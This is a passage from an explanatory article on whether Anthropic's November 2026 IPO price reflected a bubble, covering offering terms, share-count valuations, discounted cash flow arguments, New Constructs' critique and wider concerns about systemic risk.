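# The AI Bubble Debate over Anthropic's November 2026 Stock Market Listing

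## What Anthropic sold, at what price, and what "bubble" means

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The offering raised a record amount of money and made Anthropic the first major AI laboratory to list, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It also set off a dispute over whether investors were paying a sensible price for a fast-growing business or inflating a bubble. Some of the dispute is about things nobody can know yet, such as Anthropic's profits in the 2030s, but a surprising amount of it arises because people count shares and measure revenue differently, and mean different things by "bubble".

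Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021 and aimed its products more at businesses and software developers than at consumers. Customers pay for Claude by subscription or by usage. The Miami Herald reported that a coding assistant that carries out programming tasks largely on its own sped up sales from late 2025. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put revenue for the nine months to 30 September 2026 at $33.2 billion, against $2.5 billion a year earlier. The net loss for the same nine months was $104 billion, most of it an accounting loss on convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed the lenders, and accounting rules record that rise as a loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treated the notes as effectively converted already and called the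 company profitable in the first half of the year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the operating result, which excludes the notes, went from a $974 million profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss in the third.

### From a confidential draft to $83 a share

A company that wants to list in the United States discloses its finances and risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission in a prospectus filed on Form S-1. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, with no price and no number of shares. A few days earlier, a private funding round had valued the company at $965 billion. In August, six of its backers told the *Financial Times* that they expected an October listing at $2 trillion, more than twice that, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026).

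Anthropic published its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, with the price and number of shares still blank. The offering would give buyers a claim on future profits but very little say over how Anthropic pursues them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The public would buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A single Class F share, which belongs to a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board.

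Draft pricing figures accidentally reached the press before the offering terms were public. On 9 November bankers received an email from a representative of Anthropic with a draft that priced roughly 866.7 million shares at between $70 and $80 each. A follow-up message told them that the pricing figures were wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) recounts the episode from reports by Reuters and *The Information*. *The Information* blamed outside lawyers for sending the wrong documents. The amended prospectus of 10 November offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78, which would have raised $64.4 billion at the top of the range, about $5 billion less than the maximum in the withdrawn draft.

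Demand then pushed up both the price and the size of the sale. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) enlarged the sale to 980 million shares and set an offer price of $83, which is what investors pay for IPO shares before trading starts. The sale therefore totaled $81.34 billion, which most accounts treat as the record. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, had raised $75 billion in June. Existing shareholders received about $2 billion of the $81.34 billion for 23.6 million shares of their own, and Anthropic received the other $79.4 billion.

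Anthropic also sold shares in a private placement, which is a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering. When the deal closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) listed seven buyers: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. Together they paid $26.0 billion for 313 million Class N shares, at the same price of $83 each. Class N shares have the same claim on profits as Class A shares but no general vote. Amazon did not take part, although some reports, including Tully (2026) in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about*, said it did. Amazon's stake, 14.6% of the shares, comes from earlier investments, as Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

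Zinner also traced how much of the $26 billion placement was new money. Close to half had already been promised to Anthropic, subject to conditions. Google paid about $10 billion, which reduced an earlier conditional offer of further financing from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD's $2.5 billion counted toward a promise to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic put AMD's chips to use. Anthropic benefits from getting this cash without having to meet the conditions, but the placement is weaker evidence of new enthusiasm than it would be if all the money were new. Five of the seven buyers also sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

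### The banks and the extra 147 million shares

Underwriters are banks that buy new shares from a company and resell them to investors at the offer price, for a fee. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led a group of 22 underwriters. The fee was 0.676% of the sale, or $550 million. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who studies IPOs, told Tully that this percentage was one of the two lowest he had seen.

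The underwriters also held an over-allotment option, or greenshoe, which let them buy up to 15% more shares (147 million) from Anthropic within 30 days at the offer price of $83. The banks sell investors 1.127 billion shares although the company has so far supplied only 980 million, which leaves them owing 147 million. If the market price drops below $83, they buy the missing shares on the exchange, which helps hold the price up. If it rises above $83, buying on the exchange would lose them money, so they exercise the option and buy the shares from the company instead.

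The banks exercised the whole option by 20 November. That added $12.2 billion and brought the public offering to $93.5 billion, and the placement brought the gross total to $119.5 billion. After fees, expenses and the existing holders' $2 billion, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion. Reports that give $81 billion, $93 billion, $107 billion or $120 billion for the money raised all refer to the same transaction; the $107 billion includes the placement and omits the option. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026), the early exercise removed the banks' need to buy shares in the open market, so that support was already gone when the shares fell below $83 the following week.

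### Who could sell, and when

The 1.127 billion shares in the offering are about 8.4% of the company, and existing holders own the rest. If those holders could all sell on the first morning, they might offer more shares than buyers want, so companies normally ask them to sign lock-ups, which are agreements not to sell for a set time, often about six months.

Anthropic's lock-up was looser at the start and longer at the end. Directors and officers other than the founders, together with current and former employees and consultants, could sell from the first day of trading, up to a cap of 10% of the group's holdings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) set out those terms from the November amendment. The final prospectus put the amount at up to 315 million shares, equal to 28% of the offering. Further releases follow 27, 48, 62 and 76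 days after the prospectus date. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a column by the fund manager Michael Kramer, gives the calendar:

| Date | Shares that holders may sell from then |
| --- | --- |
| 19 November 2026 | up to 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | up to 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | up to 353 million |
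| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | about 1.7 billion |

After that, more shares are released for sale roughly every two weeks following each earnings report. Kramer says the releases continue over the next year until no restrictions remain, which would be around late 2027. The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that could still be issued through options, staff awards and convertible notes.

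Kramer, writing on 20 November with the shares at $88.30, expected this supply to weigh on the price. Ritter saw a benefit, because staff who can sell on the first day give buyers shares to buy, which may smooth early trading. Both effects are plausible. The schedule sets how many shares holders may sell, but how many they will sell is unknown. Neither smoother trading nor a price that falls because supply has doubled is strong evidence about Anthropic's value or future profits.

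### Why reports of the company's value disagree

On 10 November, two business outlets used the same price range of $70 to $78 a share but reported different valuations for Anthropic. *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation* (Sorace, 2026) put the company's value at up to $1.02 trillion, while *Anthropic's lower-than-expected IPO valuation might not top SpaceX* (Forlini, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion. Neither was mistaken, because there are two ways to count the shares, as *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* (Singh) explained.

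Market value is the share price times the number of shares outstanding, meaning those already issued and owned. Fully diluted value also counts shares that may be issued later, including those from options, which let staff buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units, which turn into shares once an employee has stayed long enough or met some other condition. The gap between the two values is very large at Anthropic because the company has paid its staff so heavily in stock.

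The amended prospectus lists 13,086,672,593 shares outstanding after the offering and the placement. Another 1.77 billion shares under options and 1.07 billion under restricted stock units bring the total to 15.93 billion. Reports later valued Anthropic at $999.5 billion when the shares stood at $75.61, which implies a share count of 13.2 billion. Most outlets quoted a value of $1.5 trillion at the $83 offer price, which implies 18.1 billion shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) attributes the $1.5 trillion to Axios as a fully diluted figure.

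| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outstanding, amended prospectus of 10 November | 13.09 billion | $1.09 trillion |
| Outstanding, as $999.5 billion at $75.61 implies | 13.22 billion | $1.10 trillion |
| Outstanding, final prospectus, with the over-allotment shares | 13.37 billion | $1.11 trillion |
| Amended prospectus, plus options and restricted stock units | 15.93 billion | $1.32 trillion |
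| Fully diluted, as $1.5 trillion implies | 18.07 billion | $1.50 trillion |

The lower share counts are consistent with each other. Anthropic sold 302 million more shares than it had planned on 10 November, which explains the rise from 13.09 to 13.37 billion, apart from small differences due to rounding and a slightly smaller placement. Without the 147 million over-allotment shares, the final count is 13.22 billion, so the $999.5 billion figure probably excludes them.

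The higher share count is harder to confirm. Even with the options and stock units in the amended prospectus, the total falls about 2.1 billion shares short of it. Adding the 15.5 billion shares restricted by the lock-up to the 1.127 billion sold to the public gives 16.6 billion, which is still more than a billion short. The $1.5 trillion figure must include other securities, perhaps convertible notes or shares that Anthropic has set aside for future awards. It is reasonable only as an order of magnitude.

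The same split between share counts explains the confusing headlines of the first trading day. *Anthropic sees valuation fall back below $2tn after strong stock market debut* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, when the shares peaked at $111.50. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) gave a value of just over $1.3 trillion at about $97 a share and compared it with the $2 trillion that people had once hoped for. The share price fell by 13% between the two figures. The rest of the difference arose because the first article used the fully diluted count and the second used shares outstanding. At the offer price, the company's value was a quarter short of $2 trillion by the fully diluted count and almost half short by shares outstanding.

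Stock market rankings generally use shares outstanding. The fully diluted count tends to be better for judging whether future profits can justify the price, because those profits will eventually be divided among all the shares. It overstates the dilution somewhat, because employees pay Anthropic when they exercise their options.

### Future cash and present sales

Multiplying a price by a share count only restates what investors paid. To judge the price, an analyst needs an estimate of value that doesn't start from it, and the standard one is the discounted cash flow. It adds up the cash a business will produce for its owners in each future year, after reducing each year's sum for delay and risk:

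Value = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here C₁ is the cash the company produces in the first year, C₂ the cash in the second, and so on. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return that investors demand for waiting and for the chance of being wrong. Suppose a company will produce $10 billion next year and $20 billion the year after, and investors want 10% a year. The first year's cash is worth 10/1.1 = $9.1 billion today, and the second year's is worth 20/1.21 = $16.5 billion. If the company closed after the second year, it would be worth $25.6 billion today.

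Companies usually keep operating after the last year analysts forecast, so analysts add a terminal value for all the years after that. If cash grows at a steady rate g from then on, the terminal value is the following year's cash divided by (r − g). With growth of 3%, that is 20.6/0.07 = $294 billion at the end of the second year, or $243 billion today, which brings the company's total value to $269 billion. Nine tenths of that comes from the years after the forecast. Raising the discount rate from 10% to 12% cuts the total by nearly a quarter, to $207 billion, even though nothing about the business has changed. Two careful people can therefore differ by hundreds of billions of dollars over Anthropic's value without either making an arithmetic error.

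Analysts can also use a reverse discounted cash flow, which starts from the market price and solves for the future profits needed to justify it. They can then debate whether any company could earn that much, rather than what the company is worth.

Either version starts from current sales, which are hard to measure for a company growing this fast. Anthropic and its investors often cite run-rate revenue, which scales a recent period up to a full year, for instance by multiplying one month's sales by twelve. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and had passed $47 billion by May 2026, or about $3.9 billion a month, according to the Miami Herald. Its actual revenue for the whole first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*.

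A run rate underestimates revenue over the next twelve months if sales keep climbing, overestimates it if customers leave, and leaves out costs. The choice of run rate also affects how expensive the shares look. The $2 trillion valuation that backers hoped for in August was 43 times the May run rate. Multiplying third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion by four gives a run rate of $68 billion. The offer price values the company at 22 times that figure on the fully diluted share count, or 16 times on shares outstanding.

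### Three meanings of "bubble"

In the strictest financial sense, a bubble is overpricing, meaning a price far above what future profits can justify. The test for overpricing is a discounted cash flow analysis, which gives a judgement about odds because the profits lie in the future. A later crash therefore does not prove that the price was too high. For example, $83 is a fair price for a share with an even chance of being worth $166 or nothing, although its owners will lose everything half the time.

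Others use "bubble" to mean buying that feeds on itself. Prices rise, the rise attracts buyers who expect to resell at a higher price, and their purchases push prices up further. This definition depends on why people buy. Just before trading began, futures contracts tied to Anthropic's shares implied a gain of 25% over the offer price, Dina reported. Someone who received shares at $83 and expected to sell them for about $104 that day needed no opinion about Anthropic's profits. Falling prices can also feed on themselves. A week before the listing, the venture investor Jack Selby warned on Bloomberg Television that a weak offering could sour sentiment towards AI stocks, and that the later expiry of lock-ups could add to a wider fall, according to EconoTimes. Self-feeding buying often leads to overpricing, but speculators can also be drawn to a share that is underpriced.

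"Bubble" can also mean an investment boom whose collapse would damage the wider economy. People who use the word this way worry about the spending on chips, power and data centres, the debt behind it, and who would bear the losses. For them, Anthropic's share price matters less than its roughly $900 billion of commitments to buy computing, which chip makers, cloud companies and their lenders are counting on. An overpriced company that owes little and that few other businesses depend on can fail and hurt only its shareholders, but the collapse of a building boom can hurt many others even if the company at its centre was fairly priced.

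People in the debate use "bubble" to mean different things. The investment research firm New Constructs argues that the shares are overpriced. Robert Reich, the former US labor secretary, worries mostly about who would bear the losses if the boom collapses. Commentators who judge whether there is a bubble from each week's share price usually mean that rising prices are attracting more buyers, whether or not they say so. Supporters respond to all of them by citing Anthropic's revenue growth. That is a reply to New Constructs, at best a partial reply to Reich, and hardly a reply to someone who thinks people are buying the shares because they went up yesterday.

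## New Constructs: the case that the price cannot be earned

The most detailed argument that Anthropic's shares are overpriced came out six weeks before they began trading. On 6 October 2026 the research firm New Constructs published "Anthropic Is The Most Ridiculous IPO of 2026", calling the planned listing "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility". The firm disputed the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic's backers then hoped for. Dina (2026) reported in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* that the firm's lowest estimate of the company's worth was $144 billion, 93% less. Some accounts round it to $150 billion.

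*Unprecedented Test Of Investor Gullibility* (Tiarsmith, 2026) attributes the note to Kyle Guske II, a senior investment analyst at New Constructs. The firm's chief executive, David Trainer, has published its warnings about IPOs under his own name since at least 2019. New Constructs sells stock ratings, research and financial data, mainly to professional investors. Its selling point is software called the Robo-Analyst, which collects figures from company filings, including footnote details that the firm says rival data suppliers miss.

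New Constructs has no trading desk and does no investment banking, so it has no obvious way to profit from a fall in Anthropic's shares, but it does have a product to promote. In *The Price Is Not Right For Anthropic and OpenAI* (27 July 2026), the firm's Trainer and Guske argued that the big AI companies lack clean, well-organised data, then recommended FinSights AI, an investment assistant that Google Cloud built on New Constructs' own data, as worth paying extra for. This is a reason for some caution about the firm's remarks on the quality of other companies' AI, but it doesn't affect the valuation arithmetic, which anyone can check.

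### From $2 trillion to the profits of 2035

New Constructs used a reverse discounted cash flow, which starts from a price and works out the growth needed to justify it. The price was $2 trillion. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion. The firm assumed that revenue would grow by 1,000% in 2026, an elevenfold increase to about $51 billion, and then double to about $101 billion in 2027. From 2028 to 2035, revenue would have to grow by 56% a year, a 35-fold increase to $3.6 trillion.

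The next input is the after-tax operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs and tax but before interest. New Constructs assumed 10%, starting immediately and lasting a decade. It put the 2025 operating margin at minus 175%, meaning Anthropic spent $2.75 for every dollar it took in. Revenue of $3.6 trillion in 2035 would be about 1.4 times what Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle now take in together, and a 10% margin on it would yield roughly $358 billion of profit. Over the latest twelve months, Nvidia, the AI chip maker, earned $184 billion on the same measure and Apple earned $136 billion.

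The firm discounted future profits to today's value at 9.33%, a rate based on seven very large technology companies. It then subtracted $518 billion for Anthropic's planned spending on cloud services and data centres, which it treated as a liability. Tiarsmith lists two more scenarios, which differ from the $2 trillion case in margin and in growth after 2027. The table adds the 2035 revenue that the growth rates imply and, for the middle scenario, the profit.

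| Scenario | Yearly growth, 2028 to 2035 | After-tax margin | Revenue in 2035 | Profit in 2035 | Value of the shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Justifies the hoped-for price | 56% | 10% | $3.6 trillion | $358 billion | $2 trillion |
| Middle | 36% | 20% | about $1.2 trillion | about $240 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| Low | 20% | 20% | about $440 billion | $89 billion | $144 billion |

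The most startling number here, the $3.6 trillion of revenue, depends heavily on pairing the highest growth with the lowest margin. At the 20% margin New Constructs used in its other scenarios, Anthropic could reach $358 billion of profit with half the revenue. That would still take extraordinary growth, about 43% a year from a starting point of $101 billion.

The profit comparison is stronger, though it doesn't adjust for inflation between 2026 and 2035. If inflation is 2.5% a year, $358 billion in 2035 would buy about as much as $287 billion buys now, which is 1.6 times Nvidia's profit rather than twice.

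### How a company as profitable as Meta comes out at $144 billion

In the low scenario, Anthropic's growth slows to 20% a year from 2028 and its margin climbs to 20% over ten years. It earns $89 billion in 2035, about what Meta earned over the past twelve months. It seems odd that a company this successful would be worth only $144 billion.

Part of the explanation is the wait, since a profit of $89 billion in 2035 is worth about $40 billion at the end of 2026 at a discount rate of 9.33%. The larger part is the $518 billion deduction. If the shares are worth $144 billion after it, the business was worth about $662 billion before it, leaving aside smaller adjustments, so the deduction removes nearly four fifths of the value.

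The figure came from Anthropic's draft prospectus, which was still confidential when its contents reached the press in late September. PYMNTS used it in the headline of *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Treating such contracts as debt is defensible. A company that signs a ten-year lease on a building owes the rent much as it would owe a bank, and analysts often count leases as debt. If demand for Claude is lower than expected, Anthropic still has to pay for capacity it cannot sell.

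But a forecast of operating profit normally already subtracts computing costs, such as Anthropic's payments for chips and cloud services. If New Constructs' 20% margin is calculated after those costs, then subtracting the contracts as well counts much of the same spending twice. The deduction is valid only to the extent that the forecast margins exclude the contracted spending, as they may for the financing part of a lease.

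Two later figures make the low value doubtful. In October, Mowshowitz found in the public prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. The public offering, including the over-allotment shares, and the $26 billion private placement together brought in about $117 billion more after costs. Anyone who bought the whole company for $144 billion would therefore get about $248 billion in cash, roughly $100 billion more than the purchase price. That makes sense only if the computing contracts are a burden greater than the value of the entire business. Mowshowitz also put the commitments at roughly $800 billion rather than $518 billion. Subtracting the larger figure would make the low scenario's value negative, but a share price cannot fall below zero because shareholders are not liable for a company's debts.

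If the deduction is a mistake, the value in the low scenario is $662 billion. That is less than half of the $1.5 trillion fully diluted value at the offer price, so the firm's conclusion still holds in this scenario, though in a much milder form.

### A simpler version of the calculation

Most of the argument can be followed with three inputs. What follows is an illustration and not the firm's own model. Suppose an investor buys all of Anthropic for $2 trillion at the end of 2026, receives no dividends, and wants a return of 10% a year until the end of 2035. Nine years at 10% multiply money by 2.36, so the company must by then be worth about $4.7 trillion. If investors in 2035 will pay 25 times a year's profit for it, that profit has to be about $189 billion. In general:

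Profit needed = purchase price × (1 + yearly return)⁹ ÷ multiple of profit

| Purchase price | Yearly return | Value needed in 2035 | Profit needed at 25 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 trillion | 10% | $4.7 trillion | $189 billion |
| $2 trillion | 15% | $7.0 trillion | $281 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | 10% | $3.5 trillion | $141 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | 15% | $5.3 trillion | $211 billion |

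An investor who paid the offer price and would accept a return of 10% a year thus needs Anthropic to earn slightly more in 2035 than Apple does today. One who wants 15%, which is not excessive for so uncertain a business, needs it to earn more than Nvidia does today. The illustration also favors Anthropic because it leaves out shares that the company will issue to staff in future years. If new awards increased the share count by 2% a year, the $141 billion would become about $169 billion.

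New Constructs' $358 billion is nearly double the $189 billion that the illustration gives for the same $2 trillion. One reason is again the deduction, which raises the amount that future profits have to justify from $2 trillion to $2.52 trillion. The required return doesn't explain the gap, since New Constructs uses 9.33%, slightly less than the illustration's 10%.

The other reason is the low value New Constructs puts on everything after 2035. In a rough reconstruction that treats all profit as cash, the profits of 2027 to 2035 in the firm's $2 trillion case are worth about $0.5 trillion at the end of 2026, so the years after 2035 have to supply the remaining $2.0 trillion. That amount grows to $4.5 trillion over nine years at 9.33%, which is between 12 and 13 times the $358 billion. A multiple that low fits a company whose profits will grow by about 1% a year for ever. New Constructs therefore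 appears to assume that Anthropic grows by 56% in 2035 and then almost stops growing.

There is a reasonable case for this, since a company with $3.6 trillion of revenue would have little of the world economy left to expand into, and investors pay less for profits that have stopped growing. Still, the choice greatly affects the result. With a multiple of about 20 and a required return of 15%, the simple formula also gives roughly $350 billion. An investor who keeps the multiple of 25 has to demand 18% a year to arrive at $358 billion. So a demanding or pessimistic buyer would need "twice Nvidia's profit" at $2 trillion, but not every buyer would.

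### Cheap models, viability and the exit of insiders

In its October report, New Constructs questioned Anthropic's business as well as the stock's price: "In short, we don't think Anthropic has a viable business." Its reasoning concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without paying the developer. Competition among hosts pushes the price of using these models towards the cost of running them. Anthropic, which keeps its parameters secret, has to charge more than that to recover its training costs. If customers consider a cheaper open-weight model good enough, Anthropic must cut its prices or lose the sale.

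As evidence, the firm compared what AI developers charge per token, which is a word or piece of a word. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. New Constructs put this at about 18 and 23 times the price of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model. But R1 was released in January 2025, a year and a half earlier, which is a very long time in this industry. The same chart lists Kimi K3, the newer Chinese model whose progress had prompted the July report, at $3 and $15. Anthropic's prices were a little over three times as high. That gap may well shrink, but companies in many industries sustain one as large, and customers were still paying Anthropic's prices. They spent $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as in the first.

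Trainer and Guske also argued that the premium should not last, because all the leading developers train on much the same material from the internet and their models will therefore reach the same limit. This argument is less convincing because developers also train their models on tasks and feedback that they produce themselves, and differ in how much computing they can afford.

The claim that Anthropic has no viable business is hard to reconcile with the scenarios. Even in the lowest one, Anthropic earns as much as Meta, which would make it viable by any ordinary standard. New Constructs probably meant the scenarios as concessions. It noted that its assumptions might be too optimistic, because Anthropic could need more cash and computing than they allowed for. If so, $144 billion is the result of one set of assumptions in which Anthropic succeeds, and New Constructs' actual opinion is bleaker.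 News reports obscured this by presenting $144 billion as the firm's valuation.

By late October, some evidence about Anthropic's viability had emerged that New Constructs had not had. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculated from the public prospectus that in early 2025 Anthropic earned about 40 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, with the cost of training new models included, and its operating margin was 8%. The operating loss in the third quarter shows that the improvement can reverse, but a business whose margin rises from minus 175% to around zero in a year does not look unviable.

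New Constructs also accused the IPO of mainly providing "exit liquidity", a supply of new buyers to whom insiders and early investors can sell. Only about $2 billion of the money went to existing holders, so the offering itself does not support this. The accusation is stronger when applied to the listing as a whole. The shares that staff and most directors could sell from the first day were worth up to $26 billion at the offer price, and the later lock-up releases are larger in total. But early investors in any successful start-up eventually want to sell, so wanting to sell is weak evidence that they think the price is too high.

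### Six weeks later

When the report appeared, the latest quarterly results available were for the second quarter. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*, postponed his own valuation until the prospectus was public. Guske valued the company without it, and his assumptions can now be compared with what Anthropic disclosed.

New Constructs' most extreme-sounding assumption, that revenue would grow 1,000% in 2026, turned out to be close to accurate. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months. If fourth-quarter revenue equals the third quarter's $17.0 billion, the year's total will be $50.2 billion, almost exactly what New Constructs assumed. In every one of the firm's scenarios, revenue doubles in 2027 and the slowdown begins only in 2028, so Tiarsmith was wrong to object that the second-quarter results directly contradicted the assumed slowdown.

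A better objection is that New Constructs' revenue figures for 2028 are well below the forecast behind the hoped-for valuation, even in the scenario that justifies $2 trillion. In August, Reuters reporter Echo Wang wrote that the valuation depended on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue that year. New Constructs' scenarios put it at about $121 billion, $138 billion and $158 billion.

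The difference is large enough to change the answer. If Anthropic took in $195 billion in 2028 and then grew by only 20% a year, as in the low scenario, its revenue in 2035 would be about $700 billion. A 20% margin would give it a profit of about $140 billion, which is what a buyer at $1.5 trillion would need to earn 10% a year in the simple illustration. But with New Constructs' multiple of 12 or 13 and its $518 billion deduction, the same profit would justify a valuation well under $1 trillion. Much of the disagreement is therefore about sales over the next two years, which will be known fairly soon, and about how investors will value a mature AI company in the 2030s. The forecast Wang described deserves suspicion because it supports a share sale, and it would require Anthropic to nearly quadruple its 2026 revenue in two years.

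The price changed as well. At $83 a share, Anthropic's fully diluted value was a quarter below the $2 trillion that New Constructs had attacked. Dividing the firm's three values by the number of shares shows what each would mean for a buyer:

| Scenario | Per share, 13.37 billion shares outstanding | Per share, 18.07 billion fully diluted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 trillion | $150 | $111 |
| $1.1 trillion | $82 | $61 |
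| $144 billion | $11 | $8 |

The middle scenario comes within a dollar of the offer price on shares outstanding, but falls about a quarter short on the fully diluted count, which is the better one for this purpose. Anthropic closed its first day of trading with a market value of $1.28 trillion, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. That is above the middle scenario on either count. Buyers at that price were relying on Anthropic to grow faster than 36% a year for eight years, unless they rejected New Constructs' deduction or its low multiple.

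The lower offer price did not meet the firm's objections. In July, Trainer and Guske had already predicted that the valuations then under discussion for Anthropic and OpenAI, about $1 trillion each, would "crater". At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion by any count of its shares.

### WeWork and DoorDash

New Constructs has named a most ridiculous IPO before, and press coverage of the Anthropic report recalled the time the firm was right. In August 2019, after reading the newly public prospectus of the shared-office company WeWork, Trainer, McBride and Guske (2019) called its planned IPO the year's most ridiculous and most dangerous. They objected to an overly risky business model, questionable governance and heavy cash losses. WeWork's last private funding round had valued it at $47 billion. The company abandoned the offering within weeks and went bankrupt in 2023.

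Anthropic resembles WeWork more than their different products suggest. WeWork signed long leases on buildings and let the space to tenants who could leave at short notice. Anthropic has signed long contracts for computing and sells much of it to customers who can switch to another model just as easily. Its founders also hold more voting control than investors in an ordinary company would accept without resistance. But WeWork's losses grew along with its sales, whereas Anthropic has already had quarters with an operating profit, and its revenue has grown much faster than WeWork's ever did.

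A year after WeWork, New Constructs turned to DoorDash, an American food delivery company. It said that a valuation of $25.4 billion, the midpoint of the range proposed at the time, would make DoorDash the most ridiculous IPO of 2020. When DoorDash raised its price, New Constructs used a reverse discounted cash flow model to calculate that the company would have to increase its share of the global market for food delivery apps from about 16% to 64% to justify the new price. New Constructs compared DoorDash with WeWork and wrote that DoorDash might never make a profit.

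On 7 December 2020, New Constructs (2020) also put the most that a rational investor could pay for all of DoorDash at $1.4 billion. It subtracted the $1.1 billion DoorDash still had in cash from the roughly $2.5 billion the company had raised since its founding, on the principle that nobody should pay more for a business than it cost to build. The result was 94% below the $25.4 billion midpoint, almost the same percentage as in the low scenario for Anthropic.

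Two days later DoorDash's shares, offered at $102, closed their first day of trading at $189.51, *DoorDash IPO stuns* (Dziubinski, 2020) reported. The following week the company was worth about $50 billion. Citron Research, an unrelated firm, then gave DoorDash the same label, according to *Citron calls this the 'most ridiculous' IPO of 2020* (Clifford, 2020). A first-day jump proves little about value, and investors who bought at its peak may have regretted it. DoorDash's later results are better evidence. The company reported a profit for 2024, so New Constructs was wrong that it might never make one, and a ceiling of $1.4 billion now looks far too low.

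One clear success and one clear failure are too few to show whether Trainer's firm is good at judging IPOs. The firm cites academic support for its work, including a Harvard Business School paper which found that portfolios built on automated analysts' buy recommendations earned unusually high returns. That finding does not show how far to trust a warning against a new listing. The DoorDash case is more useful for interpreting the Anthropic report. The firm had good reason to say that DoorDash's price required a great deal of growth, but went badly wrong when it inferred a very low limit on what the company could be worth.

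## Robert Reich and others: the case that the public is left with the risk

New Constructs wrote for people deciding whether to buy Anthropic's shares, but Robert Reich worries more about people who will bear the losses without having chosen to buy any. Reich was US labor secretary under President Bill Clinton and is now an emeritus professor of public policy at Berkeley. He published *The Anthropic Bubble* (2026) on 19 November, the first day of trading, when the shares closed at $97. He wrote that Wall Street and Silicon Valley were cheering the offering, but that "it should be booed on Main Street".

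Reich was alarmed by "this increasing amalgam of high-risk AI and high-risk finance", and above all by who supervises it. He added that he would not be raising the alarm if he trusted the Trump administration to keep watch, but he did not. Much of his argument is therefore about regulators rather than Anthropic, and someone who trusts regulators more could accept the rest and be much less worried. His warning did not depend on a falling share price, since the shares were still 17% above the offer price that evening.

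Reich also had doubts about the business. In his July column *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026), he described asking people in the AI industry who would buy their products once AI had destroyed millions of jobs, and getting no answer. This is incomplete as an argument about Anthropic, because a company that replaces part of its payroll with Claude is a paying customer, at least until its own customers run short of money. The worry about jobs also conflicts with the worry about a bubble, which does its damage if AI earns too little. If AI takes over that much work, AI companies will probably earn a lot, and a worker whose retirement fund owns some of them is slightly better protected than one whose fund does not.

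Gary Gensler, an economist at MIT and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told CNN three days before trading began that "it's already a bubble," as Landymore (2026) recounted in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*. He meant investment, which some estimates put at $800 billion a year for AI infrastructure. When a new technology attracts spending on that scale, he said, the spending levels off and then shrinks. He declined to say when this would happen, but said "the only question is if it's a soft recession or something more dramatic."

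Here "bubble" means a building boom whose collapse hurts the wider economy. Gensler is probably right that the spending will shrink at some point, but without a date the prediction is hard to refute, and it implies little about Anthropic's share price. A slump in data centre construction would hurt chip sellers first. It might make computing cheaper for Anthropic, as the glut of fibre-optic cable after 2001 made bandwidth cheap for the internet companies that survived.

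### Scherer and Blakeley on who hands the risk to whom

Matt Scherer made the argument about risk in more detail. He had written an October report with Maya Jenkins of Americans for Financial Reform on how to protect people when the AI bubble bursts. On 2 November, Scherer (2026) argued in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* that workers, small investors and retirees would bear the losses when Anthropic's bills came due.

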